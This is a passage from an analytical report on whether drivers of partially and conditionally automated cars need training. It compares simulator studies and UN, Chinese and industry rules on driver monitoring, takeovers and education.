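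Almost nothing goes wrong on ordinary trips, but in this programme the trainee repeatedly finds that her expectations were mistaken, which should make her less complacent. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, trained drivers trusted the car about as much as untrained ones but watched the road more. Confidence in oneself is different from trust in the car, so researchers should also ask drivers before the final test whether they expect to cope with an unusual event. If 85 per cent say yes and 70 per cent succeed, the group is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A programme that widened this gap could do harm even if it improved drivers' skill.

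The objection that training fades is harder to answer because nobody has measured how quickly this kind of skill declines. Suppose a session initially reduces failures by 15 percentage points, and the benefit halves every six months. Refreshers that fully restore it would give an average benefit of 10.8 points if taken every six months, or 8.1 points if taken yearly. Without refreshers, the average over ten years would be only 1.1 points. Under these assumptions, a single course at the dealership would hardly be worthwhile. The trial could check the assumed rate of decline by testing some drivers after three months and others after a year.

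Training can also shift blame to users. Wang and colleagues' course covered the legal consequences of reacting too late in a takeover, and a manufacturer could cite a driver's certificate as proof that she should have coped. A proper trial with published failure rates for trained drivers would undermine that argument and make it harder to treat each crash as one person's lapse. If 15 per cent of trained drivers still crashed in a novel event, the manufacturer would know that even a successful course leaves some drivers unable to cope, and would have a reason to redesign the car or restrict where the system works.

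### Training compared with changes to the car

Few people take a voluntary course, whereas designers can put a safety feature in every new car. In the British trial, only 3 to 16 per cent of those offered any of the five interventions used it. If 16 per cent of drivers took the programme and it halved their failures, it would prevent 8 per cent of failures among all drivers. A feature fitted to every car would need to prevent only 8 per cent of failures to match it. Helman and Weekley found that people were more willing to engage with training when they thought it would help them get a licence, so a course that was compulsory or unlocked the Level 3 feature would compare better with a safety feature.

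Driver monitoring can help people look up sooner. *Using Driver State Detection in Automated Vehicles* reports that alerting drivers whenever they were distracted during the drive increased situation awareness and improved takeovers. It also tested an earlier takeover warning for distracted drivers. The earlier warning suits Level 3 better, because constant alerts would prevent drivers from reading, the main attraction of the system.

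Longer warnings would probably help drivers more than any course when a hazard is known well in advance. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Wan and Wu in which drivers performed best, with fewer crashes, when they had between 10 and 60 seconds' notice. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 2.2 km in 60 seconds. A road authority can send the location of planned roadworks that far ahead, but the car's sensors cannot give that much notice of a stationary vehicle hidden behind a lorry.

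Some designs try to improve the driver's decision directly. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Ozone*, tested a windscreen display that outlined in red the hazards a driver appeared to have overlooked. It raised the rate of successful takeovers by about 8 per cent, but only ten drivers took part. Such a display also depends on software that recognises the hazard, so it could outline a car in the blind spot but would be unlikely to outline spilled paint that the software had classified as a lane marking.

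A better minimal risk manoeuvre protects a driver who does not respond. It also gives a driver who does respond less reason to rush, if the car can reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in its lane. But it would not help a driver who responds by steering into traffic, as most of the drivers who crashed in Schnebelen and colleagues' simulator did. A car that resisted steering into an occupied lane would deal with that mistake more reliably than yearly training in checking mirrors.

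The case for training is strongest when these features have nothing to detect, as when the car follows spilled paint towards an excavation. A Level 2 driver or a safety operator must then recognise the danger herself. A Level 3 driver who is reading, as the system allows, has no reason to look for the paint and may not see it, so no course can prepare her to respond.

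## What laws and standards now require of the human

Few of the young drivers in the British trial used the training researchers offered them. A course for drivers of automated cars would probably also reach few people unless a law or standard required it. The main international rules for these cars do not require such a course. They give the manufacturer many duties but leave the driver's preparation almost entirely to others.

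Most of these rules come from a forum of governments at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), in which Japan, China and the United States also take part. The forum writes regulations for type approval. A manufacturer gives a national authority a sample vehicle and design documents. The authority checks these against the regulation but does not assess the people who will drive the car. Other countries that apply the regulation then recognise the approval.

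### Five texts compared

For Level 2, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Driver Control Assistance Systems. For Level 3, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers the Automated Lane Keeping System, the kind that the hidden driver imitated for the Dutch assessors. The United Nations lists 57 parties to Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021. But even after a car is approved, people can't use its Level 3 system in a country until that country's law provides for Level 3 driving. The market analysts S&P Global name Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few countries whose laws do. They expect advanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 until 2030, so Regulation 171 will probably affect far more drivers.

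A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems is close to becoming law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the forum had adopted it, but it will not count as adopted under the underlying agreement until the end of January 2027, and only if no more than a fifth of the countries in that agreement object. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the vote in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

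China published its mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, in August. It is due to take effect on 1 July 2027 for passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). A Chinese delegate had told a UN working party in January that the national rules built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, as GlobalAutoRegs' record of the UN sessions shows. (GlobalAutoRegs is a website that tracks vehicle regulations.)

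The fifth text, *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021), is voluntary. It sets out 155 questions for companies that develop Level 3 and Level 4 cars. The code came from L3Pilot, a European research project whose 34 partners included 13 carmakers. Twenty-one of the code's 24 authors worked for carmakers or their suppliers.

| Text | Whom it binds | Mandatory? | Training content | Hours | Test of the person | Refreshers | Practice with novel events |
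| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Manufacturers | Yes, for approval | Topics for information materials only | No | No | No | No |
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Manufacturers | Yes, for approval | No | No | No | No | No |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 (Level 3 and above) | Manufacturers | Not yet in force | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
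| China's GB 44721-2026 (Levels 3 and 4) | Manufacturers | From July 2027 | Topics that makers must explain to users | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| L3Pilot code (Levels 3 and 4) | Nobody | No | The developer decides whether drivers need a course | No | No | No | No |

"None reported" means that published summaries of the text mention no such requirement. Summaries can omit minor duties, so these entries are less certain than a plain "no". Licensing and traffic law also differ between countries and may fill some of the gaps. The table is therefore evidence that vehicle rules and one industry code are weak on training, but it does not show that every country's driving test is. By comparison, US airline rules require pilots to practise specific manoeuvres in a simulator.

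### Telling drivers about the limits

Regulation 171 comes closest to setting out what drivers should be taught. In addition to the user manual, the manufacturer must provide clear information free of charge, for example in documents or videos or on a website. This information must remind drivers of their responsibilities and explain what the system can and cannot do, how to override it, and how the car behaves when it reaches or exceeds its limits. Manufacturers must use language that a non-technical audience can understand, and must not mislead customers about the level of automation.

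According to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), China's standard similarly requires manufacturers to explain the car's level of automation, its abilities and limits, its control strategy, and how the user's role changes. They can do this through their websites and the car's screen as well as the manual.

Drivers do not have to read the information that manufacturers provide. In the introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee "that these materials are appropriately reviewed and understood by the driver". The information may not reach everyone who drives the car. Someone who rents one, for example, is unlikely to look up the manufacturer's website before driving.

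Reading a manual may not be enough to prepare drivers either. In the Warsaw experiment, nearly everyone who had read one failed to follow its advice to take over in bad weather. DeGuzman and Donmez found that a lesson on the driver's responsibility helped more than one on the system's limits. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to cover both topics but sets no minimum for either, so a short reminder on a web page might satisfy the requirement on responsibility.

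A stricter rule could require the car to keep the system off until the driver had watched a video and answered some questions about it. This would be inexpensive, but it would show only that the driver had remembered the system's limits for a few minutes. She might still fail to act on them in fog six months later.

Manufacturers also cannot list limits they don't know about. Under Regulation 171, a manufacturer must declare each limit that the car could pass without detecting it, and convince the authority that the car is still safe to use. But if nobody at the company has thought of spilled paint that looks like a lane marking, that case will be missing from both the declaration and the owner's video.

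Regulation 171 relies on the driver to handle what the system cannot. In its introduction, UNECE explains that these systems cannot handle every situation and that the driver must always be in control. It also accepts that a system may be unable to follow every country's traffic rules when it proposes or starts a manoeuvre, and expects the driver's continued involvement to compensate for this. Bainbridge described the same reliance on people in industrial plants. Approval under the regulation requires that the car can monitor the driver, but not that anyone has prepared the driver for this role.

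### Checking hands and eyes

The original 2024 text of Regulation 171 requires the car to detect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether her eyes, or at least her head, are turned towards something relevant to driving. If she looks away while the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h, it must respond within the times below. The last column shows how far a car would travel in that time at 130 km/h.

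| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | Asked her to look back | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeated the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Told her to take over the steering, or all of the driving, at once | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begun to bring itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

Manufacturers may act sooner. A separate sequence of warnings applies when the driver's hands are off the wheel, with the first after five seconds, or after ten if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

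This regulation did not apply to Uber's test car in Tempe, but the crash illustrates what such limits could achieve. On an earlier pass along the same road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. A car that followed the regulation would have begun to stop before she looked up. Just before the crash, however, she looked down for only about five seconds. At the slowest setting the regulation permits, the first warning could have come at about the moment she looked up by herself, one second before the impact. Such monitoring might have broken her habit earlier in the evening, but at that setting it would have done little to help her in the last seconds.

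The regulation also requires the car to lock a driver out of the system for the rest of the trip if her inattention has made it begin a safe stop more than once. She can switch the system on again the next time she starts the car, without taking a lesson or proving that she understands her role. Uber's managers, by contrast, retrained or dismissed operators they caught using phones.

A driver who has looked away counts as visually engaged again after looking back for a "sufficient duration", which depends on the situation but can be as short as 0.2 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 7 metres in that time, and the driver can hardly work out what the traffic ahead is doing. Manufacturers must have a way to deal with drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods, so a driver should not be able to meet the requirement indefinitely with a quick glance every few seconds.

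UNECE acknowledges that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". Yet the regulation defines disengagement as an inability to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene, so the system monitors the driver's hands and eyes for signs of a mental state. The people in the Leeds simulator who had to listen for letters would have passed the hand and eye checks, although the task weakened their steering.

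Checking whether drivers have their hands on the wheel is also becoming less important. Regulation 171 now allows hands-free driving on motorways, according to S&P Global. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists further proposals from March 2026 that would change how cars detect driver disengagement and handle hands-off driving on motorway-like roads. When drivers take their hands off the wheel, their gaze becomes the main evidence that they are supervising the car.

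A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away from the road, so Regulation 157 deals with what happens when the car issues a takeover request. Its introduction, as the legal database Lexploria reproduces it, calls for a safe handover and a car that can stop if the driver does not respond properly. According to UNECE, the car must also suspend whatever the driver is doing on its built-in displays when it issues the request. This removes one reason to keep looking down, but it does not affect a phone, a laptop or a book.

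This rule may not be enough to prevent unsafe takeovers. In Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment, the side screen also stopped showing text before the takeover request, yet many drivers still steered into a lane that was not clear.

### From readiness to ability

*Technical study for General Safety Regulation, driver assistance monitoring systems DAMS*, by the British transport research company TRL, has a heading that reads "Available, ready, able and willing driver". In the proposed training session with the queue behind the lorry, the driver is available if she is in her seat, and ready if she is awake and has looked up from her book. She is able to take over only if she can see that the next lane is full and brake instead of steering into it. She is willing if she accepts that driving is now her job. A course could improve her ability and willingness, but the checks in these regulations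 mostly concern whether she is available and ready.

The Chinese standard is ambiguous about whether cars must check a driver's readiness or ability. China Daily writes that Level 3 cars must monitor drivers' "readiness to take over control", while 蔺 uses the term 接管能力, which is closer to "ability to take over". Neither explains what the car has to measure. A camera can check readiness by detecting closed eyes or an empty seat. To check ability, the car would have to predict how a particular driver would handle the current traffic, and Liang and colleagues could not reliably predict even how soon a driver would respond. Chinese cars will therefore probably check readiness under either wording.

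Draft Regulation 185 divides automated systems into those that need a "fallback user", who resumes control on request, and those that do not. AUTOCRYPT, a technology supplier, summarises the draft and a companion text with the same technical requirements in *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026). According to the summary, a system that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. This improves on an alarm followed by a handover, because a car that follows the rule should not hand control to someone who is asleep.

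How well the check shows that a user is ready depends on where she has to look. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal from April to divide the relevant area into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the system and the situation, the user might need to have looked at only one zone or at several. If authorities were lenient, a Level 3 driver who had looked only at her instruments might count as ready. Regulation 171, by contrast, does not count looking at the instrument panel as visual engagement.

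If they were strict, the car would in effect make sure that she had done part of the first step of the CHAT routine before it handed over control. That would come closer to verifying a skill than any of Regulation 157's handover rules described here. But the Nottingham experiment showed that glancing at a mirror does not prove she has understood what is in it.

The rules also set a standard of driving competence for the automated system that they do not apply to the person who takes over from it. Under the UN text, as AUTOCRYPT summarises it, an automated system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its design domain. China's standard compares the system with a qualified and attentive driver, according to 蔺. Yet a Level 3 car that reaches the edge of its design domain can hand control to a licence holder who has been reading for half an hour and has never practised a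 takeover.

### Testing the car on a sample of drivers

A manufacturer could fairly argue that designing a car untrained people can control is better than training them. Regulation 171 takes this approach. The manufacturer must design the system so that drivers can still control the car when the system fails, reaches its limits or switches off, allowing for their reaction time. For example, the manufacturer might limit how sharply the system can steer. The requirement gives no figure for reaction time, so the manufacturer has to justify its own assumptions to the authority.

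Cao and colleagues go further for Level 3. Their code recommends "customer clinics", in which people try the system in a laboratory, on a test track or on the road. Before approving the design, the developer should ask whether drivers respond when they have to retake control, whether they can understand and predict the system's limits in conditions such as fog or with animals on the road, and whether their behaviour changes as they get used to the car. The code calls for a sample that is representative by characteristics such as age and gender.

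Of the requirements and recommendations in the five texts, this comes closest to verifying that people can cope. But it tests a sample of drivers before the car goes on sale, not the person who later buys it. The samples may also be small. If 30 people face an event and all of them handle it, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. The result also applies only to the event that the developer staged, so a clinic that tests drivers in fog gives little reassurance about how they would handle spilled paint.

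The code also has a part on driver training. Its central question, which the developer answers yes or no, is "Is a training course necessary for drivers?" If the answer is yes, further questions cover whether the developer has planned the course and chosen a method, such as instruction by a dealer, online lessons, virtual reality or a digital assistant. The code gives no criterion for deciding whether a course is necessary. Cao and colleagues explain that many of their questions have no right answer and that "no" may be appropriate. They strongly recommend that developers record the reason for not addressing a question.

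A written reason would help a crash investigator see whether the company had considered training and why it had decided against it. But two companies with almost identical cars could make opposite decisions about training and both follow the code.

Under the code, developers address the question about a course in the concept and design phases, before the company has seen how ordinary owners use the car. After launch, the code recommends that developers look for loss of driving skill, excessive trust and misuse, and keep educational material available. These are the right problems to look for, but the code's questions on training do not include a refresher course as a response. For Level 2 systems, the code refers developers to a code of practice from 2009, 15 years before Regulation 171 came into force.

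Draft Regulation 185 could give training a more formal role. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the March 2026 session, the working group's Japanese co-chair explained that the draft relies more on companies' safety management, monitoring after launch and a safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough. If a manufacturer argued that takeovers were safe because its customers took a course, an authority could ask for evidence that the course worked, but a manufacturer that didn't make this argument wouldn't have to provide that evidence.

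Much will depend on a guidance document that explains what evidence authorities should expect. The document was still a draft in the spring, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) indicates that the drafters expected to restructure it before a UN meeting in September.

Monitoring after launch can also miss evidence that instructors need. Regulation 171 defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision with the system switched on in which someone needs medical help or a safety device such as an airbag goes off. If a driver notices the car following spilled paint and steers away in time, her takeover does not count. Instructors would learn more from comparing her response with that of a driver who hit something than from studying the crash alone.

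### What governments could add

Neither of the two UN regulations in force prevents a government from requiring training. According to its introduction, Regulation 157 leaves rules on driver behaviour to individual countries, and a separate UN forum on road traffic safety was discussing those rules. A government that writes Level 3 driving into its law could therefore require a lesson before first use or a question in the theory test, or leave drivers to learn by themselves.

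In the introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE identifies two ways to improve drivers' knowledge. One is "the upgrade of the education and reassessment of drivers". The other is a common standard for displays, warnings and controls, so that a driver who learns one manufacturer's system can safely use another's. These are aims, not requirements, but they show that the governments who wrote the regulation knew it alone would not give drivers enough knowledge.

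The difference between education and reassessment matters because most drivers passed their test long ago. If people drive for fifty years and equal numbers start each year, a change to the learner's test reaches 2 per cent of drivers a year. After ten years, four in five drivers would not have taken the new test. Reassessment could reach everyone sooner, but a country would have to provide examiners and equipment for millions of people who already hold a licence.

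A common design for warnings would also make training more likely to transfer, because the takeover request in the simulator would look and sound like the one in the driver's own car. People who move between cars would be less likely to misread a signal, which is a particular danger in rented or borrowed cars. But a common design would not help in a silent failure, when the system gives no warning.

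### Paid operators have less protection on paper

A Level 2 car approved under UN Regulation 171 must have a system that monitors the driver's eyes and can stop the car if the driver ignores the system. No equivalent UN rule yet covers remote assistants who advise robotaxis. According to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, draft Regulation 185 and its annexes refer to remote functions 19 times but define only one, remote termination. The proposal calls for definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in the next version, and for a clear statement of which aspects the regulation covers.

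These definitions would matter for training because the tasks differ. A person who monitors twenty vehicles has to notice the one in trouble. An assistant who answers a question about a school bus has to read an unfamiliar scene from camera images, and one who intervenes may have to direct a damaged vehicle out of traffic. A regulation that treats all of this as "remote support" cannot specify what each person should practise. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* (2026) lists remote assistance among the topics that the first version of the UN rules did not address, so a requirement is unlikely before a later version.

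Safety operators fall outside type approval for a different reason, because they supervise vehicles still in development and the procedure assesses vehicles that manufacturers consider ready for approval. China's standard will create more of this work because it requires manufacturers to carry out road tests during development, as well as simulations and tests at dedicated sites. The reports on the standard mention no training requirements for safety operators. Local rules may not make up for this, as the NTSB's criticism of Arizona after the Tempe crash suggests.

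Paid operators probably receive much more training than private drivers, because their employers have their own reasons to provide it. Employers can also use voluntary guidance for remote assistants from the industry consortium AVSC. The training programmes that companies described to Senator Markey differed considerably, perhaps for good reasons, such as differences in the help their vehicles need. But without a common minimum standard or test, a city that licenses two of these services would have no simple way to tell whose assistants are better prepared for situations such as encountering a school bus.

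## Why no common training standard has formed

A licensing authority can adapt its driving test to new technology, as Britain's did by requiring learners to follow a satnav. In the RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), the charity's director, Steve Gooding, said further change to help new drivers understand automation seemed inevitable, but the challenge would be "in making that training happen". Six years later, no common standard exists. Possible reasons include divided authority, the lack of an agreed skill to test, differences between cars, and the cost to carmakers. Some experts also think a car should not need a specially trained driver.

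### One driver, two authorities

A vehicle authority approves the car, and a licensing authority tests the driver. When a Level 3 car approaches roadworks, the vehicle authority can check that the car issues a takeover request, and the licensing authority can check that the driver knows how to merge, but neither checks whether the driver can merge after reading a book for half an hour.

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) argue in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* that it is no longer feasible to certify drivers and vehicles separately. They draw on a workshop at Delft with 11 invited experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The experts considered existing driving tests outdated because they focus on controlling a traditional car. They also said that regulators interpret vague policies differently and that carmakers seem to know too little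 about driver training.

But the British authority added a satnav to its driving test without a new vehicle regulation, and it could add questions about automation the same way. Divided authority better explains why nobody has written a standard covering the driver and the car together.

Licensing authorities also receive mixed advice. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, reports divided opinion on whether automation should change formal driver training and the driving test. A 2020 analysis based on a literature review and stakeholder consultations concluded that custom training for drivers of self-driving vehicles could be worthwhile but need not become a licence requirement. Driving examiners, however, unanimously thought that the most common driver assistance systems deserved attention. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the examiners meant systems that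 many learners will use in their first car.

### A skill that nobody can name

Examiners can only test skills that someone has described. Before designing the CHAT lesson, Shaw and colleagues interviewed ten experienced drivers and qualified driving instructors, recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. The instructors had taught for almost 15 years on average. None of the ten could name a new operational skill that drivers of automated cars would need. Most thought basic driver training was enough, reasoning that "if you can drive a full car, you can drive 'half a car'".

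The interviewees thought the manufacturer or dealer should be responsible for teaching drivers to use a particular system. They disagreed about licensing. Some suggested a separate licence for each level of automation, or a probationary period before a driver moved up a level. Most agreed that anyone in a car with a steering wheel and pedals must be fully trained in manual driving.

Ten people recruited this way cannot represent British instructors, and few of them knew much about automated cars. The interviewers may also have confused them by describing Level 3 as "mid-range" or "partial" automation, since SAE uses "partial" for Level 2. The instructors generally said that drivers should not read or use a phone even briefly, which is correct at Level 2 but not at Level 3. Still, instructors who see nothing new to teach are unlikely to ask licensing authorities for a new test.

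The interviewees may also have been partly right. Shaw and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers may already have some of the key skills, and that the difficulty is in applying and maintaining them when the car does most of the driving. A test on one day cannot detect whether a driver who checks her mirrors perfectly will still do so after a month of automated commuting.

Researchers had raised training earlier, but not very prominently. Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues interviewed twelve researchers in April and May 2015 for *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (2017). The interviewees had worked in the field for an average of 19 years, and they largely agreed that it could be unsafe to remove someone from the driving task and then expect them to supervise the car and regain control.

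Only three of the twelve published statements mention training or educating drivers. Marjan Hagenzieker made the clearest case for it, arguing that driving and supervising need different training and skills, and that drivers' manual skills deteriorate as they use them less. New courses would therefore have to maintain driving skills as well as teach supervision. Karel Brookhuis expected training and licensing to "change dramatically", and Nick Reed wanted drivers to learn what the systems can do.

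The low count may partly reflect the questionnaire, which focused on research challenges, benefits, deployment and public acceptance. The experts' agreement is also weaker evidence than twelve independent opinions would be, because nine of them took part in the same European project. All twelve edited their own statements and became co-authors of the paper.

Such agreement soon proved to have little influence. Some of the researchers had said that automated vehicles should not be on public roads until they had been proved safe, but that October Tesla introduced Autopilot, which could steer for minutes without the driver's hands on the wheel. Kyriakidis and colleagues compare the experts' warnings with a 1951 report on air traffic control that had already described people as poor monitors of automatic machines.

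There is also no accepted way to measure whether someone is ready for novel events, which is a good reason to keep events like spilled paint out of a pass-or-fail driving test. But aviation authorities required training for surprise when knowledge of how to provide it was still limited, so the lack of a measure does not always prevent a standard. It also does not explain why a theory test would leave out the difference between Level 2 and Level 3, which an examiner can check with a written question.

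### Twenty-six things to know

*What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (2019), by Casner of NASA and Hutchins of the University of California San Diego, makes the most concrete proposal for a minimum standard. It lists 26 things every driver should know before using a partially automated car, even a rented or borrowed one.

| Subject | Items | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The automation | 11 | A software update can change the car's behaviour |
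| The driver | 10 | Vigilance drops after about 15 to 20 minutes |
| The driving task | 5 | It helps to decide when to use the automation before getting in |

The proposal follows the history of airline automation. At first, manufacturers added information to the manuals, which grew from 342 pages for a Boeing 727-200 in 1970 to about 1,500 for a typical Boeing 757 in 1983. Airlines later taught pilots how the automation works, how people behave when they use it, and how it changes the job. Casner and Hutchins point out that the American crash rate did not fall immediately when warning systems became mandatory, or as advanced autopilots spread to about half the fleet. It approached its present low level in the late 1990s and early 2000s, while airlines were adopting this training.

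The timing fits their argument, but it can't show that training caused the improvement. Airlines also select their pilots and bring them back for practice. Casner still criticizes carmakers for not making a similar effort, saying "I see assumptions" in Jalopnik's *Automation Transformed How Pilots Fly Planes*.

Carmakers could argue that cars differ too much for one standard. Casner and Hutchins describe three meanings of "lane-keeping" alone. One car steers itself within the lane, another lets the driver steer but intervenes forcefully if the car drifts, and a third only warns the driver. The rules for drivers differ too. According to S&P Global, mainland China prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3, but European rules allow it on motorways at Level 2.

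These differences are a reason not to standardise lessons about buttons. They matter much less for the 15 items on the driver and the driving task, which apply to almost any Level 2 car. Some facts about equipment are also general, such as that mud can disable a radar sensor in the grille and a mattress on the roof can block a camera. Casner and Hutchins argue that teaching underlying concepts would help a driver in an unfamiliar car, and cite Casner's earlier research on pilots who transferred what they learned in a small aircraft to an airliner simulator.

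Software updates are a harder problem. If a car receives one update a year that changes what its driver has to do, a lesson given at purchase will be five updates out of date after five years. The list includes a warning to drivers that this can happen, but a standard would also have to require someone to tell them what had changed.

The proposal also has weaknesses as a standard. It sets no teaching hours, test or practice, so a leaflet covering all 26 items could satisfy it. It relies on people acting on what they know, which most of the Warsaw drivers did not do in the fog. Casner and Hutchins concede that reminding drivers of the limits of their attention "does not enjoy a history of success". One item is that the car cannot drive itself for any length of time, which is right for Level 2 but wrong for Level 3, so Level 3 drivers would need a separate version of the list.

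Casner and Hutchins acknowledge that driver education has a poor record of preventing crashes, and that studies showing little effect helped American schools justify dropping it. They reply that most teenage crashes resulted from aggressive driving or alcohol, whereas a driver who sees automation do something unexpected soon gets the impression that it still needs her attention. That is plausible for that one drive, but drivers in the week of simulated commutes became less attentive as they gained experience, so the effect of one surprising demonstration might not last.

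### Who pays for the lesson

Casner and Hutchins see a version of the prisoner's dilemma when people drive rented or borrowed cars. A carmaker that trains its customers also protects other makers' cars when those customers drive them, so each maker can hope that the others will pay for the training.

Suppose a lesson costs a maker €50 per customer and prevents €80 in crash costs. If the maker bore the full cost of crashes in its own cars and the customer drove no others, it would gain €30 from the lesson. If half the savings came from crashes in other makers' cars, it would save only €40 and lose €10, even though society still gained €30. If only a tenth came from other makers' cars, it would save €72 and still gain €22. Customers' use of other makers' cars therefore explains little outside rental fleets.

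Liability probably explains more. At Level 2, the driver remains responsible for the driving. If the maker bore only a tenth of the cost of crashes, the same lesson would save the maker €8, far less than the lesson cost. At Level 3, the maker is liable while the system is driving, according to S&P Global. This gives the maker a stronger reason to prevent crashes, but instead of training drivers it could improve the car, restrict where the system works, or stop selling the system.

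The experts at the Delft workshop also found it hard to say who is responsible when the system is driving but needs a person to intervene. Suppose a driver takes over and hits a car three seconds later. She and the maker could dispute whether her steering or the short warning was to blame. A training standard would give a court a benchmark for her preparation, which either side might prefer to avoid. This motive is conjecture, since none of the interviews or statements described here documents a maker opposing a standard for that reason.

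### Fewer Level 3 cars, for now

Three large carmakers have recently retreated from Level 3. S&P Global reports that BMW is discontinuing its system in the 7 Series when it updates the model in 2026. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable. S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its system from the S-Class and EQS too. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025, citing cost, the complexity of validation and limited consumer interest.

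The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, but buyers could seldom use them because they worked only in good weather on approved German motorways, and until recently at no more than 60 km/h. Liability and slow changes to national law also discouraged the manufacturers.

The retreat from Level 3 makes a training standard harder to justify because much of the standard's cost is fixed. If a country spent €5 million on designing a module and preparing examiners, the cost per driver would be €1,000 with 5,000 Level 3 drivers but only €10 with 500,000. The retreat also leaves fewer drivers whose experience could help researchers improve the course.

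However, manufacturers are replacing these systems with more advanced Level 2 ones. BMW's new system allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms the manoeuvre with her eyes. She is responsible throughout, so she needs to learn how to supervise the car rather than how to take back control after reading a book. This shift weakens the case for takeover training but strengthens the case for much of what Casner and Hutchins proposed.

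A training standard for Level 3 drivers may become more urgent again. S&P Global says other carmakers, from China to North America, have publicly confirmed plans for Level 3, and it expects cheaper sensors and better computing to make later systems more viable. China's mandatory standard for approving Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles takes effect in July 2027. If these plans succeed, a country that waits until it has many Level 3 drivers to start developing a course will not have one ready for the first of them. However, S&P Global sells forecasts to the industry, and it still expects Level 3 to advance more slowly than Level 2.

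### Cars that should not need a trained driver

Several of the researchers Kyriakidis and colleagues interviewed would rather remove the need for a backup driver than train one. Neville Stanton said automated vehicles were meaningful only if people did not have to drive, supervise or accept liability. Until then, he preferred automation that monitors a human driver and intervenes when the driver makes a mistake. Maxime Flament thought the industry would not introduce Level 3 unless the car could reach a safe state when the driver failed to respond.

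The philosophical idea of *meaningful human control*, which originated in debates about autonomous weapons, offers a way to decide what to ask of the driver. It has two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to people's reasons for acting or not acting. Tracing requires at least one person who understands the system's real capabilities and willingly accepts moral responsibility for what it does. A car that follows spilled paint towards an excavation fails the tracking condition, because its passengers have an obvious reason to avoid the hole. A driver who does not know that the car can mistake paint for a lane marking cannot satisfy the tracing condition.

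Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, tried to work out how much a driver must be able to do at each level of automation. They started with a newly licensed European driver, taking her skills from driving test requirements, her rules from an international convention on road traffic, and her responses to unfamiliar situations from advanced driving courses. They then estimated how many of these she would need at each level.

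| | No automation | Level 2 | Level 3, depending on where the system works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skills | 128 | 114 | 43 to 114 |
| Rules | 254 | 250 | 66 to 250 |
| Responses to unfamiliar situations | 65 | 81 | 34 to 81 |

At Level 2 the driver needs 14 fewer skills but 16 more responses to unfamiliar situations, such as working out which tasks the car has taken over. At Level 3 she may use few of her skills while the system drives, but she must be able to use all of them when it hands back control. Heikoop and colleagues therefore say that relying on her as a fallback is misplaced. They suggest that designers or control-room operators may be better suited to bear responsibility.

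The counts give checking the oil the same weight as braking, and nobody has tested them against real driving. The researchers found little research on automation and driving skill, so they had to infer many of the numbers. More seriously, the last row of the table cannot measure readiness for an event such as the paint spill, because a response that a course can list and teach is no longer a response to something wholly unfamiliar.

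Transferring responsibility also does not help the driver in the moment. A designer may deserve the blame for a car that follows painted lines toward the excavation, but cannot steer it away. A control-room operator would need to see the images, understand them and respond within seconds. The argument for transferring responsibility is a reason to stop selling cars that depend on an unprepared driver, but it does not help people who already own one. Casner and Hutchins put the average age of cars on the road at about 11 years, so cars sold in 2026 will need supervision well into the 2030s.

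Participants in Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop used the same idea but reached a conclusion more favourable to training. They proposed assessing drivers continuously, with regular checks that change with each new system or software update. They also suggested offering driver training in modules, like continuing professional education, and making more use of simulators.

Repeated checks would suit changing cars better than one test at the age of 17, but they would be expensive. A half-hour check for a million drivers each year would take 500,000 hours, or about 333 examiners each testing for 1,500 hours. The workshop began with a presentation on meaningful human control, so it is unsurprising that participants agreed the concept is essential. Calvert and Zgonnikov do not test whether assessed drivers crash less. They also write that a Level 3 driver must remain vigilant at all times, which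 is stricter than SAE's definition, so a course based on their description would teach Level 3 drivers to do a Level 2 driver's job.

### Three possible forms of a standard

A standard could be a module in the licence test, a check that the maker runs before someone first uses the system, or a certificate for paid operators only.

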